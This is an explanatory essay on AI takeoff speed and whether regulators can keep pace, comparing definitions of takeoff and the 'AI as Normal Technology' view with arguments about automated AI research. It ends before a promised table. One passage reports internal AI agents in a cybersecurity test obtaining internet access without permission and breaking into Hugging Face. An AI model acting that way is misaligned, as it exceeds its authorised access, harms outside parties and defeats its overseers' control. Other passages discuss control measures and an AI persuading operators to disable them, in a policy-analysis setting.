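# Takeoff speed and whether institutions can keep pace with AI

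## What takeoff speed means and why governance depends on it

Takeoff speed is the pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) moves from roughly human-level usefulness to capabilities far beyond it, or to transforming the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject much of its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff speed matters to anyone who writes or relies on regulation because most regulation develops gradually. A government notices a harm, passes a rule, finds that the rule works badly in some cases and amends it. Road safety law developed this way over decades, while cars were already in use. The method works only if institutions can complete these steps before the harm becomes irreversible. People who study AI disagree about whether institutions will have enough time to do so.

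Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave several reasons to think a slow takeoff would go better. Safety researchers do not know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their present work may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, they would have time to work on something close to the eventual technology. Concern would also spread far beyond specialists, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord guess that the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. Competitors would have time to catch up with the leader, which would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now, though the two are unsure whether that is good overall.

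If world output doubled in a single year, growth would be about 30 times faster than today, according to Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024). If technology sped up by the same factor, a century of inventions would arrive in a little over three years, and governments can barely keep up as it is. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the developments that could come in such a period, and predicts that they would force hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. This isn't evidence that such growth is coming, but it explains why people who think it might be don't trust a gradual approach to governance.

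### Four things that run together

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves after it reaches a given level, which is a separate question from when it gets there (the timeline). Two forecasters can both expect human-level AI in 2035 but disagree completely about how capable AI will be in 2036.

Writers often confuse when AI-driven change will come with how fast it will happen. Weinberg's *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades?* compares the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI soon speeds up its own development, with *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect change over decades. The title is about timing, but Weinberg traces the disagreement to two assumptions about speed, one about whether AI coders can greatly accelerate AI development and one about whether advanced AI can transform the physical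 economy quickly.

The word "slow" adds to the confusion. A post on the forum LessWrong, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that people will predictably take "slow takeoff" to mean "AI is a long way off", and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The term can mislead because weaker systems become useful and start changing the world earlier in a gradual takeoff, so someone who expects a "slow" takeoff may expect upheaval sooner than someone who expects a "fast" one.

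Continuity is a separate matter again. Progress is continuous if it contains no sudden jumps, and that puts no limit on how fast it goes. Suppose some measure of AI capability stands at 1 and doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3. It reaches 2 at month 12, 4 at month 18 and 8 at month 21, passing through every value in between. If the pattern held, the next doublings would take about six weeks and then three, and the whole infinite series would fit inside 24 months. (Something physical would break the pattern first.)

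A regulator might need nine months to get from noticing a problem to having a rule in force. If it starts at month 0, the systems will be about 1.7 times as capable when it finishes as when it started. If it starts at month 12, they will be four times as capable, even though progress never jumps. Conversely, a discovery could deliver two years of progress overnight and be followed by ten years of little progress. That would be discontinuous, but regulators would have a decade to catch up, provided the jump itself did nothing irreversible.

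Growth in capability is different from change in the wider world. Capability is what a system can do when tested. Change in the world also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, along with the changes in work and organisation this requires. A model might draft excellent contracts for years before most law firms rearrange their work around it. If model development stopped tomorrow, offices would still be reorganising around the existing models for a long while.

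### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's test

Bostrom's clock starts when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence and stops when a machine becomes radically superintelligent. As Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, summarises the chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Behind the categories stands a simple model:

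$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because people would invest more and then because the AI would do most of the work (he called that point the "crossover"). He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though a slow one "cannot be excluded" (quoted in Brundage, 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*). Grace was not convinced, because many projects attract more effort without growing large enough to rival the rest of the world in improving themselves.

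This measures only capability, so the economy could look much the same at the end of the period as at the start. The starting point is also vague, because an AI system can outdo people at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy, which makes it hard to say when it becomes "human-level".

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on world economic output, which doesn't require defining human-level AI or superintelligence. Takeoff is slow if the world completes a four-year doubling of output before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent now, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster global growth than anyone alive has seen. The test shows whether strong AI transforms the economy before extremely strong AI does.

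In a note for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo generalised the test for "slow" takeoff and checked it against history. He asked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, with no earlier doubling in as few as 4,000 years. The other case was probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records for that period are sparse. So even a doubling that takes 1,000 years can fail the generalised test for "slow". The ratio measures acceleration, and the test identifies changes fast enough to be a problem for parliaments only because it uses periods of four years and one year.

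Bostrom measured takeoff speed by how long capability takes to rise and Christiano by economic output, so the same future can be slow by Bostrom's measure and fast by Christiano's. A LessWrong post, *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, divides the economy into the part that AI drives and the rest. The AI-driven part may grow very quickly and still be too small to noticeably change total output until just before it dominates.

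A reply in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a numerical example of this. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human work, so world output is human output, set at 1, plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, and the total goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was about 0.01, so the total grew from roughly 1 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output carries that past a full doubling, which makes this takeoff slow by Christiano's test.

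If AI output grows tenfold each year instead of tripling, the conclusion reverses. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and the total rises from 1.125 to 2.25. Over the previous four years, AI has added only about 12 per cent to the economy.

Neither calculation determines how long AI systems take to go from human level to superintelligence. If companies ran ever more copies of slowly improving systems, AI output could rise tenfold a year even if that transition took thirty years. Bostrom would call this takeoff slow, while Christiano would call it fast. The labels would be reversed if weaker AI doubled world output over four years and a single system then went from human level to superintelligence in a weekend.

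Other writers define takeoff differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count anything that takes years as slow, so they would call a three-year takeoff slow where Bostrom would call it moderate. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily automate 100 per cent.

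| Definition | Clock starts | Clock stops | "Slow" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level machine intelligence | Radical superintelligence | Decades or centuries |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Near human-level AI | AI far beyond people in almost all areas, or doing almost all productive work | Years or decades |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate 100% | No label; the answer is a length of time |
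| Christiano | No single start | First one-year doubling of world output | A complete four-year doubling comes first |

A regulator would want to know the time between the first usable warning and the point of no return, but that interval has no standard definition, and none of these measures quite captures it. Christiano's test gives a result only once world output is already exploding, and an AI system could do irreversible damage before it affected output at all. Bostrom's measure is closer to the fear of losing control of AI, but it starts at a moment nobody may be able to identify.

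### Two forms of gradual governance

Sectoral governance means regulation of AI by the bodies that already oversee each field of use. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage that Weinberg quotes, point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its supervision of medical devices. If a company wants to sell software for reading chest scans, the FDA can use its existing staff and legal powers to judge the product by what it does for patients, without taking a position on superintelligence. But this kind of oversight applies to uses, and a model that a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general AI models) runs only on its own premises may have no use that any sector's regulator covers.

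Resilience is society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, rather than to stop a technology from existing or spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" (quoted in the summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. For example, a hospital that keeps offline backups and has practised working on paper can get through a cyberattack no matter which AI model helped the attacker.

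Part of resilience's appeal is political. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay in the same series, treats investment in resilience as less restrictive than limits on what AI companies may release. It argues that such limits fall on the companies that build the tools rather than the malicious actors who cause the harm, and can cut the public off from beneficial uses. The newsletter post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses the related term "adaptation" for measures that take effect outside the model, against risks that remain as capabilities spread despite developers' safeguards. But backups cost money and drills take staff time. Resilience requires less foresight about the particular harm than a targeted rule does, but it still needs lead time.

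### What the common yardsticks measure

Arguments about takeoff speed rely heavily on two measures. One is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series, which uses a 50 per cent success rate. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours, or that it is reliable enough for a job where one failure in a hundred is too many. Analysts usually plot the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line on the chart means that the horizon is growing exponentially.

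A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how such a score can work in the case of a similar index for mathematics. Each model $i$ gets an ability $\theta_i$. Each question $j$ gets a difficulty $b_j$ and a number $a_j$ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a right answer is then

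$$\sigma(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. With $a_j = 1$, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance, and a model one unit above it has about 73 per cent. This lets analysts compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI then stretched the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, to match the ECI. The points have no natural zero and no translation into hours saved or jobs changed.

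Both yardsticks also depend on the tasks used to build them. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, but warns that those three lean on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore train models on the tasks. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Neither yardstick measures diffusion. Time horizons can rise sharply while hospitals, courts and factories carry on as before, so they don't directly measure Christiano's kind of takeoff.

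### Where the positions part

Weinberg's two assumptions correspond closely to two of the three questions people disagree about. One is whether AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop better ones, compounds. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, something like the 12, 6, 3 series could follow. But if improvements get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, laboratories could automate a lot of research and still see only steady progress.

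People also disagree about whether AI must be widely adopted before it becomes dangerous. Harm from banks or hospitals relying on bad systems cannot occur until they adopt those systems. But harm that needs only one capable model and one malicious user, or one model that its developer can no longer control, might arrive while most of the economy has barely changed.

Institutional lag is the time from a new capability or harm to an effective response, including detection, decision, implementation and correction. A two-year lag would be tolerable if dangerous capabilities took decades to mature, but in the 12, 6, 3 series the whole takeoff lasts two years.

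## The case that institutions can keep pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform economies and societies over decades, which would give even a slow legislature time to notice problems and correct its own mistakes. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They see AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they reject the idea, common among both hopeful and fearful forecasters, that it resembles a new species. They present this forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

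The argument about speed has five steps:

1. Invention, innovation and diffusion are separate stages.
2. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not automatically speed up the other two.
3. Progress is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm.
4. Large effects on society therefore take decades.
5. People and institutions can adapt in that time.

The last step needs an extra assumption, which is that institutions will use the time well.

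### The stages and what slows them

In this scheme, invention means developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation means turning those methods into products, and diffusion is the spread of those products. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed the pair's work for Jotwell in 2026, gives an example from law. Building the next version of a language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and listed ways to measure each stage and obstacles that slow it.

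| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding among researchers |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps people | Unreliable models; the need to learn from use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

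Herding is the tendency of researchers to crowd into whichever approach is currently working best. In their September follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) suggest that AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new approaches. They describe the history of AI as a ladder on which each rung makes it easier to get a computer to do something new, and nobody knows how many rungs remain. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference misjudged the distance when they hoped that ten men could make significant progress towards general AI in two months.

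A new method can also do well on tests without leading to a useful product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and neglects the harder-to-test skills that lawyers use in their work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, describes a related problem that they call the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a model can do and what it does every time. If an AI agent gets each step of a task right 95 per cent of the time and never catches its own mistakes, it will finish a twenty-step task correctly only about 36 per cent of the time.

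This gap has probably narrowed since April 2025, at least in programming. In their newsletter in May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code or logs that outsiders would need to check the result. But they acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

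Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers in many fields can make AI reliable only by putting it to use and seeing what goes wrong. AlphaZero played chess against itself and became better than any human in three hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. Better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which gives developers better data for the next version. But each round happens on real roads, and the process has taken more than two decades. Some problems are hard to foresee in a laboratory. Second Thoughts mentions Waymo's driverless cars crowding into a parking lot and honking at one another in the middle of the night.

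Much of what employees know about how their company works is never written down, so a model can't read it. Companies keep other knowledge as trade secrets, and privacy rules put some data off limits. To discover something new about people or societies, AI systems may need experiments such as drug trials or tests of economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will allow anyone to scale up such experiments quickly, and don't think societies should.

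Second Thoughts gives a possible reply. AI systems can learn some skills, such as programming, largely in the laboratory, and a system that becomes superhuman at programming might acquire general abilities that help it in other fields. If so, it might need much less real-world practice than self-driving cars did. How fast innovation can go depends heavily on how well skills transfer between fields, and the history of self-driving cars can't settle that.

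### Safety and reorganisation

Epic, which supplies software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to wait for a long track record before they rely on a new tool. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the argument, notes that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools.

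Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give millions of people access to a new model overnight, but we can't infer from this what they use it for. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most American doctors reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation would also constrain doctors who wanted to hand over their decisions to AI entirely.

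Changes are slowest when they require whole organisations to rearrange themselves. The main historical example is the electrification of factories, taken from the economist Paul David (1990). Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email* that around 1900 most factories ran on a massive steam engine that turned overhead shafts, which drove the machines. With electricity, it made more sense to put a small motor on each machine, but factory owners took decades to do this. According to David's figures, which Buteau cites in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to reach half. Productivity growth rose by around five percentage points in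 the 1920s, once the motors had spread.

Steam followed a similar course. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) describes, found that steam power raised productivity noticeably only after 1830. At first, the industries that used it were too small a part of the economy to make much difference, and employers had to move workers into factories to get the full benefit.

These cases are good evidence that people can take a generation to reorganise around a much better technology, but weaker evidence that adopting AI will take as long. Factory owners had to rebuild for electricity, but a sufficiently flexible AI system might fit itself into an existing job, as Second Thoughts points out. Companies that adopt it quickly could also drive the cautious ones out of business. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the most persistent obstacles are often outside the company.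 Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone involved can see how much this costs.

### Why faster research would not remove the limits

None of this requires AI research to slow down. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed, some readers warmed to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these readers had misunderstood it, and that effects on the world would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They apply the same argument to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human involvement. An AI system might improve its own design, but a better design can't supply a hospital's missing data or persuade a legislature to change the law. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

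Narayanan gave a more detailed example in a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. He divides software engineering into three roughly equal parts, which he calls "decide, execute, deliver". Engineers first work out what to build, then write the code, and then check it, fit it into the customer's systems and take responsibility if it fails. AI now writes most of the code, but companies employ a growing number of software engineers. If writing code took no time, the other two-thirds of the work would remain, and an engineer could finish only one and a half times as many projects. Narayanan thinks deciding and delivering have expanded to fill the time saved.

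Mounk asked why AI wouldn't take over those parts too. He suggested that new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start, and that agents able to judge which problems are worth solving might arrive in three, five or ten years. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics who accept his timescale but expect a larger transformation. It also affects the timescale, because if the new companies outcompeted the old ones within ten years, nobody would have to wait for the old ones to reorganise. Current employment figures can't rule this out, because people still do the deciding and the delivering.

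Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence brings greater power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans can alter the climate, though they differ little biologically from ancestors who had only simple tools. Their added power comes from knowledge, technology and large organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They divide the feared route to loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, into two steps. Capable systems first gain power, and people then lose control of them. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step is unavoidable, so they try to make sure that powerful systems will share human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining so much power.

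Engineers already have ways to keep automated systems under human control. They can give a program access only to the data it needs for its task, make its actions reversible, or install a circuit breaker that shuts it down when it crosses a safety threshold. When a job requires superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because the person would soon start approving them without checking.

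Methods like these might fail if an AI system could persuade its operators to switch them off. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe that chance limits anyone's accuracy in such tasks, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. The writer Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected our ancestors for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had meant people using tools. Better tools, including AI, improve people's performance, so advances in AI often raise the standard that an AI system acting alone would have to beat. This is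 a fair answer as long as people working with AI do better than AI alone. In chess they no longer do, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control depends on most important tasks being unlike chess.

### The policies that follow

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. If they are right, sectoral regulators are well placed to act, and governments can worry less about how fast capabilities improve.

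Their second recommendation is to collect better evidence. They think nobody can put a well-founded probability on an AI catastrophe. As the Austin ML Journal Club explains in its summary, insurers can price fire risk from actuarial records, but no comparable record exists for risks from advanced AI. They therefore want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right, for instance by funding research on AI risks and requiring companies to be more transparent. They are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into an early-warning system for when AI agents become capable enough to have large effects in a given field.

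They favour resilience partly because they expect to be surprised. In 2021 Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published predictions that they call "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. Few people foresaw how attached some users would become to AI companions, and the wave of AI election manipulation that many predicted has not materialised.

Their fullest example of resilience is cybersecurity, which they discuss in the later Knight First Amendment Institute essay on extraordinary intervention. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers knocked major websites offline. In response, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and released fixes faster. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Automated programs that search for flaws have outperformed human experts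 for years, and anyone can download them, but they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. For biological weapons, the authors recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, or limiting who may have powerful AI. Inspectors could enforce limits on nuclear weapons, at great expense, because the weapons require enriched uranium. But the techniques for building AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the models anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, a government would need to license models, restrict downloadable ones and perhaps control what researchers publish. A single discovery that made training cheaper could then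 undo all these controls and expose a society that had neglected its other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that nonproliferation would concentrate power in the few companies and officials left with access. They don't reject every restriction, though. They call export controls on chips a modest measure, and think that testing models before release could give defenders extra time.

"AI as Normal Technology" adds that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A full comparison would also count the harm of forgoing those measures if AI turns out not to be normal, and weigh each harm by how likely it is. Since the paper holds that nobody can estimate those probabilities well, its argument shows that restrictions are risky, but not that they are riskier than the alternative.

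### What a fast takeoff would change

The argument would fail if takeoff were fast in the economic sense. Narayanan rejects the idea that AI will transform most work within a year or two, but he told Mounk that if it did, policies such as retraining would be useless because "nothing can happen fast enough". The only thing left to prepare for would be mass joblessness.

A fast takeoff in capability alone might leave the argument about jobs intact, since hospitals and law firms could keep reorganising at their usual pace. It would weaken the argument about safety more because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their later essay, an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt AI. They regard their economic and safety arguments as largely independent, and say that a reader can consistently accept one without the other.

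Sectoral regulators would remain useful against harms that spread as organisations adopt AI, but of little use against other harms. Resilience measures would still help, but only those already in place when the danger arrived. Better evidence would become more valuable, provided that someone collected it in time to act on it.

If AI progress sped up, the case against nonproliferation would become harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most. If capabilities double every two years, a six-month delay makes little difference, and defenders lose little by waiting. If they double every three months, the same delay makes the restricted models four times as capable as those everyone can use, and defenders with early access could do a great deal in that time. Whoever held the restricted models would also have a much larger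 advantage over everyone else, the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

Their approach to control, which is to restrict a system's access and monitor its actions, should work on systems that people understand reasonably well. It would face the hardest test if new systems arrived faster than engineers could study them, or could get around limits that had contained earlier ones. Control would then depend much more on the systems' own aims, which is why alignment researchers work on those aims.

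### Can the thesis be wrong?

A reader of the AI as Normal Technology newsletter asked what would refute its thesis. If slow and fast diffusion both count as normal, and so do small and large harms, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who write the newsletter, have given the objection some support. In their guide, they call the core of their view a "very weak claim", one that many readers find almost tautological, and write that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. When the *AI 2027* team asked them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, they declined because they don't think such scenarios are meaningful.

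They do make some claims that could be proven wrong. They expect the world in 2027 to look much like the world in 2025. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion can be tested by experiment, although the one about persuasion is narrower than it first appears. They give little weight to a study in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. They also say that their claims about obstacles outside the technology will come under much more strain if AI agents cross the thresholds their early-warning project is meant to detect.

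The objection holds against the general framework, since almost any history would fit the idea that many steps lie between a capability and its effects on society. The claim that those steps take decades can be tested, because a sudden transformation of the economy would refute it. But evidence for it can accumulate only slowly, and many people who expect a sudden acceleration would also predict a few quiet years first. Ohm prefers to settle the matter by placing the burden of proof on those who think the coming decades will be unlike anything in the history of technology. That is a reasonable starting point for a legislator with no other information, but it leaves open how much evidence should change the legislator's mind and whether that evidence could arrive in time.

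### Do gradual effects make AI normal?

Other critics accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion but reject their conclusion. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that benchmarks can mislead, that models are often unreliable and that safety-critical fields adopt them slowly, but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI has so far affected jobs about as gradually as other general-purpose technologies did, but calls it abnormal because it keeps producing dangerous abilities that its developers did not anticipate. He concludes that governments may need to keep some products off the market.

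In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they infer safety from slow effects on jobs. Their argument about jobs rests on diffusion, while their argument about misuse rests on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society prepares. The objection therefore applies to readers who worry less about AI because unemployment is low, but not to Narayanan and Kapoor. They still need separate evidence for each kind of danger, and the history of computer security provides some. For biological attacks, they rely on the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment and on the hands-on skill required, which are different from the obstacles that protected computer networks.

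A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to mental work, and the post asks what would be left for them if machines replaced brains as well. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that more and more jobs would consist of directing and supervising AI systems, and points out that the Industrial Revolution also redefined almost all work. But supervision is itself mental work, so this answer holds only if AI stays worse at it than people, or if people insist on keeping it for themselves.

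Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples give the least support to the fifth step of the argument, that institutions can adapt in the time available. Narayanan told Mounk that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with the effects of social media. He and Kapoor write that veto points and procedure hamper the American federal government, which has yet to enact even measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing requirements. They see this as a reason to repair ordinary policymaking, because emergency powers would leave it as weak as before. Another reader, writing from Argentina, observed that the approach assumes capable regulators, working courts and organisations with time to spare, and that much of the world has none of these.

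## The case that institutions will be outrun

People who expect AI to outrun institutions argue that progress could accelerate sharply inside a handful of companies if AI systems come to do most of the research that produces better AI systems. This could happen even if hospitals and law firms take decades to reorganise, because the research depends on neither. The most dangerous systems would exist first inside those companies, out of reach of the agencies that regulate medicine, finance or aviation. Some of the harms these systems might cause, such as a pandemic or a seizure of power, would be irreversible, so rules against them would have to exist before the acceleration began.

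Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). These employees have inside knowledge of the technology, but their employers also profit when people believe that AI is about to become very powerful.

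### From automated research to irreversible harm

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Chan and colleagues cite these figures as signs that AI research automation is well under way. They think companies may automate AI research before most other work because it is mainly digital and success is often easy to measure. Trade secrets and privacy rules, which slow AI down in other fields, also get in the way less when a developer is studying its own work.

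But AI can write most of the code without doing most of the research. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's report on its July 2025 workshop describes a more skeptical view, that AI is a mundane extension of existing software tools. Compilers took over writing machine code long ago, and programmers moved on to harder problems.

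The next step in the argument is that automated research accelerates. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Today a few thousand people work on the most advanced models. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers. Those systems would help build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again.

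New chips take years to design and manufacture, which seems to limit how fast AI can improve itself. But developers can also get more out of the chips they already have. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that better software alone might make AI dramatically more capable, and that this could outpace society's ability to prepare. Whether the self-improvement would continue or fade depends on diminishing returns and computing power. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) allows for both outcomes, and counts cases where the gains "quickly fizzle out" as self-improvement too.

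A developer always has a new model before its customers do. If the model speeds up research, the developer has a reason to use it privately for as long as possible, since selling it would help competitors catch up. Some harm could therefore come from systems that nobody outside the company has used. In 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

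Sectoral governance applies to uses of AI, which leaves a gap when a developer uses a model internally to build its successor. The FDA has no power over a model that writes training code in the developer's data centre, and a banking or aviation regulator would have nothing to inspect there either. The acceleration in AI development might be over by the time somebody turned the successor into a medical product.

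Some newer rules apply to frontier developers themselves, including California's frontier AI law, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. Chan and colleagues think existing reporting rules leave governments badly informed. Some don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for AI research, and others don't specify what companies must measure and report. Legislators could close these gaps with familiar kinds of regulation. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises banks as institutions. The argument counts against regulating AI only by its uses, but it doesn't show that governments can't supervise the companies that develop it.

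Delays in making rules do the most damage where defence is slower than attack. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. In cybersecurity, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI, so defence might never fall behind. The argument therefore requires at least one serious kind of AI failure to be both irreversible and likely enough to justify acting early.

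Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence about benefits and risks comes in. This is more cautious than demanding strict limits immediately. But a legislature that has no time to learn from its mistakes would also be unable to repair a bad rule in time. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

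### AI 2027

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues turn the argument into a mostly month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They track its acceleration with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how the company trains and runs its models. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Overall progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on growth in computing power, which the multiplier doesn't cover.

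The last column of the table below shows how much algorithmic progress OpenBrain would make, at each multiplier, while a regulator spends nine months getting a rule into force. Progress is measured by how long it would have taken at the old pace.

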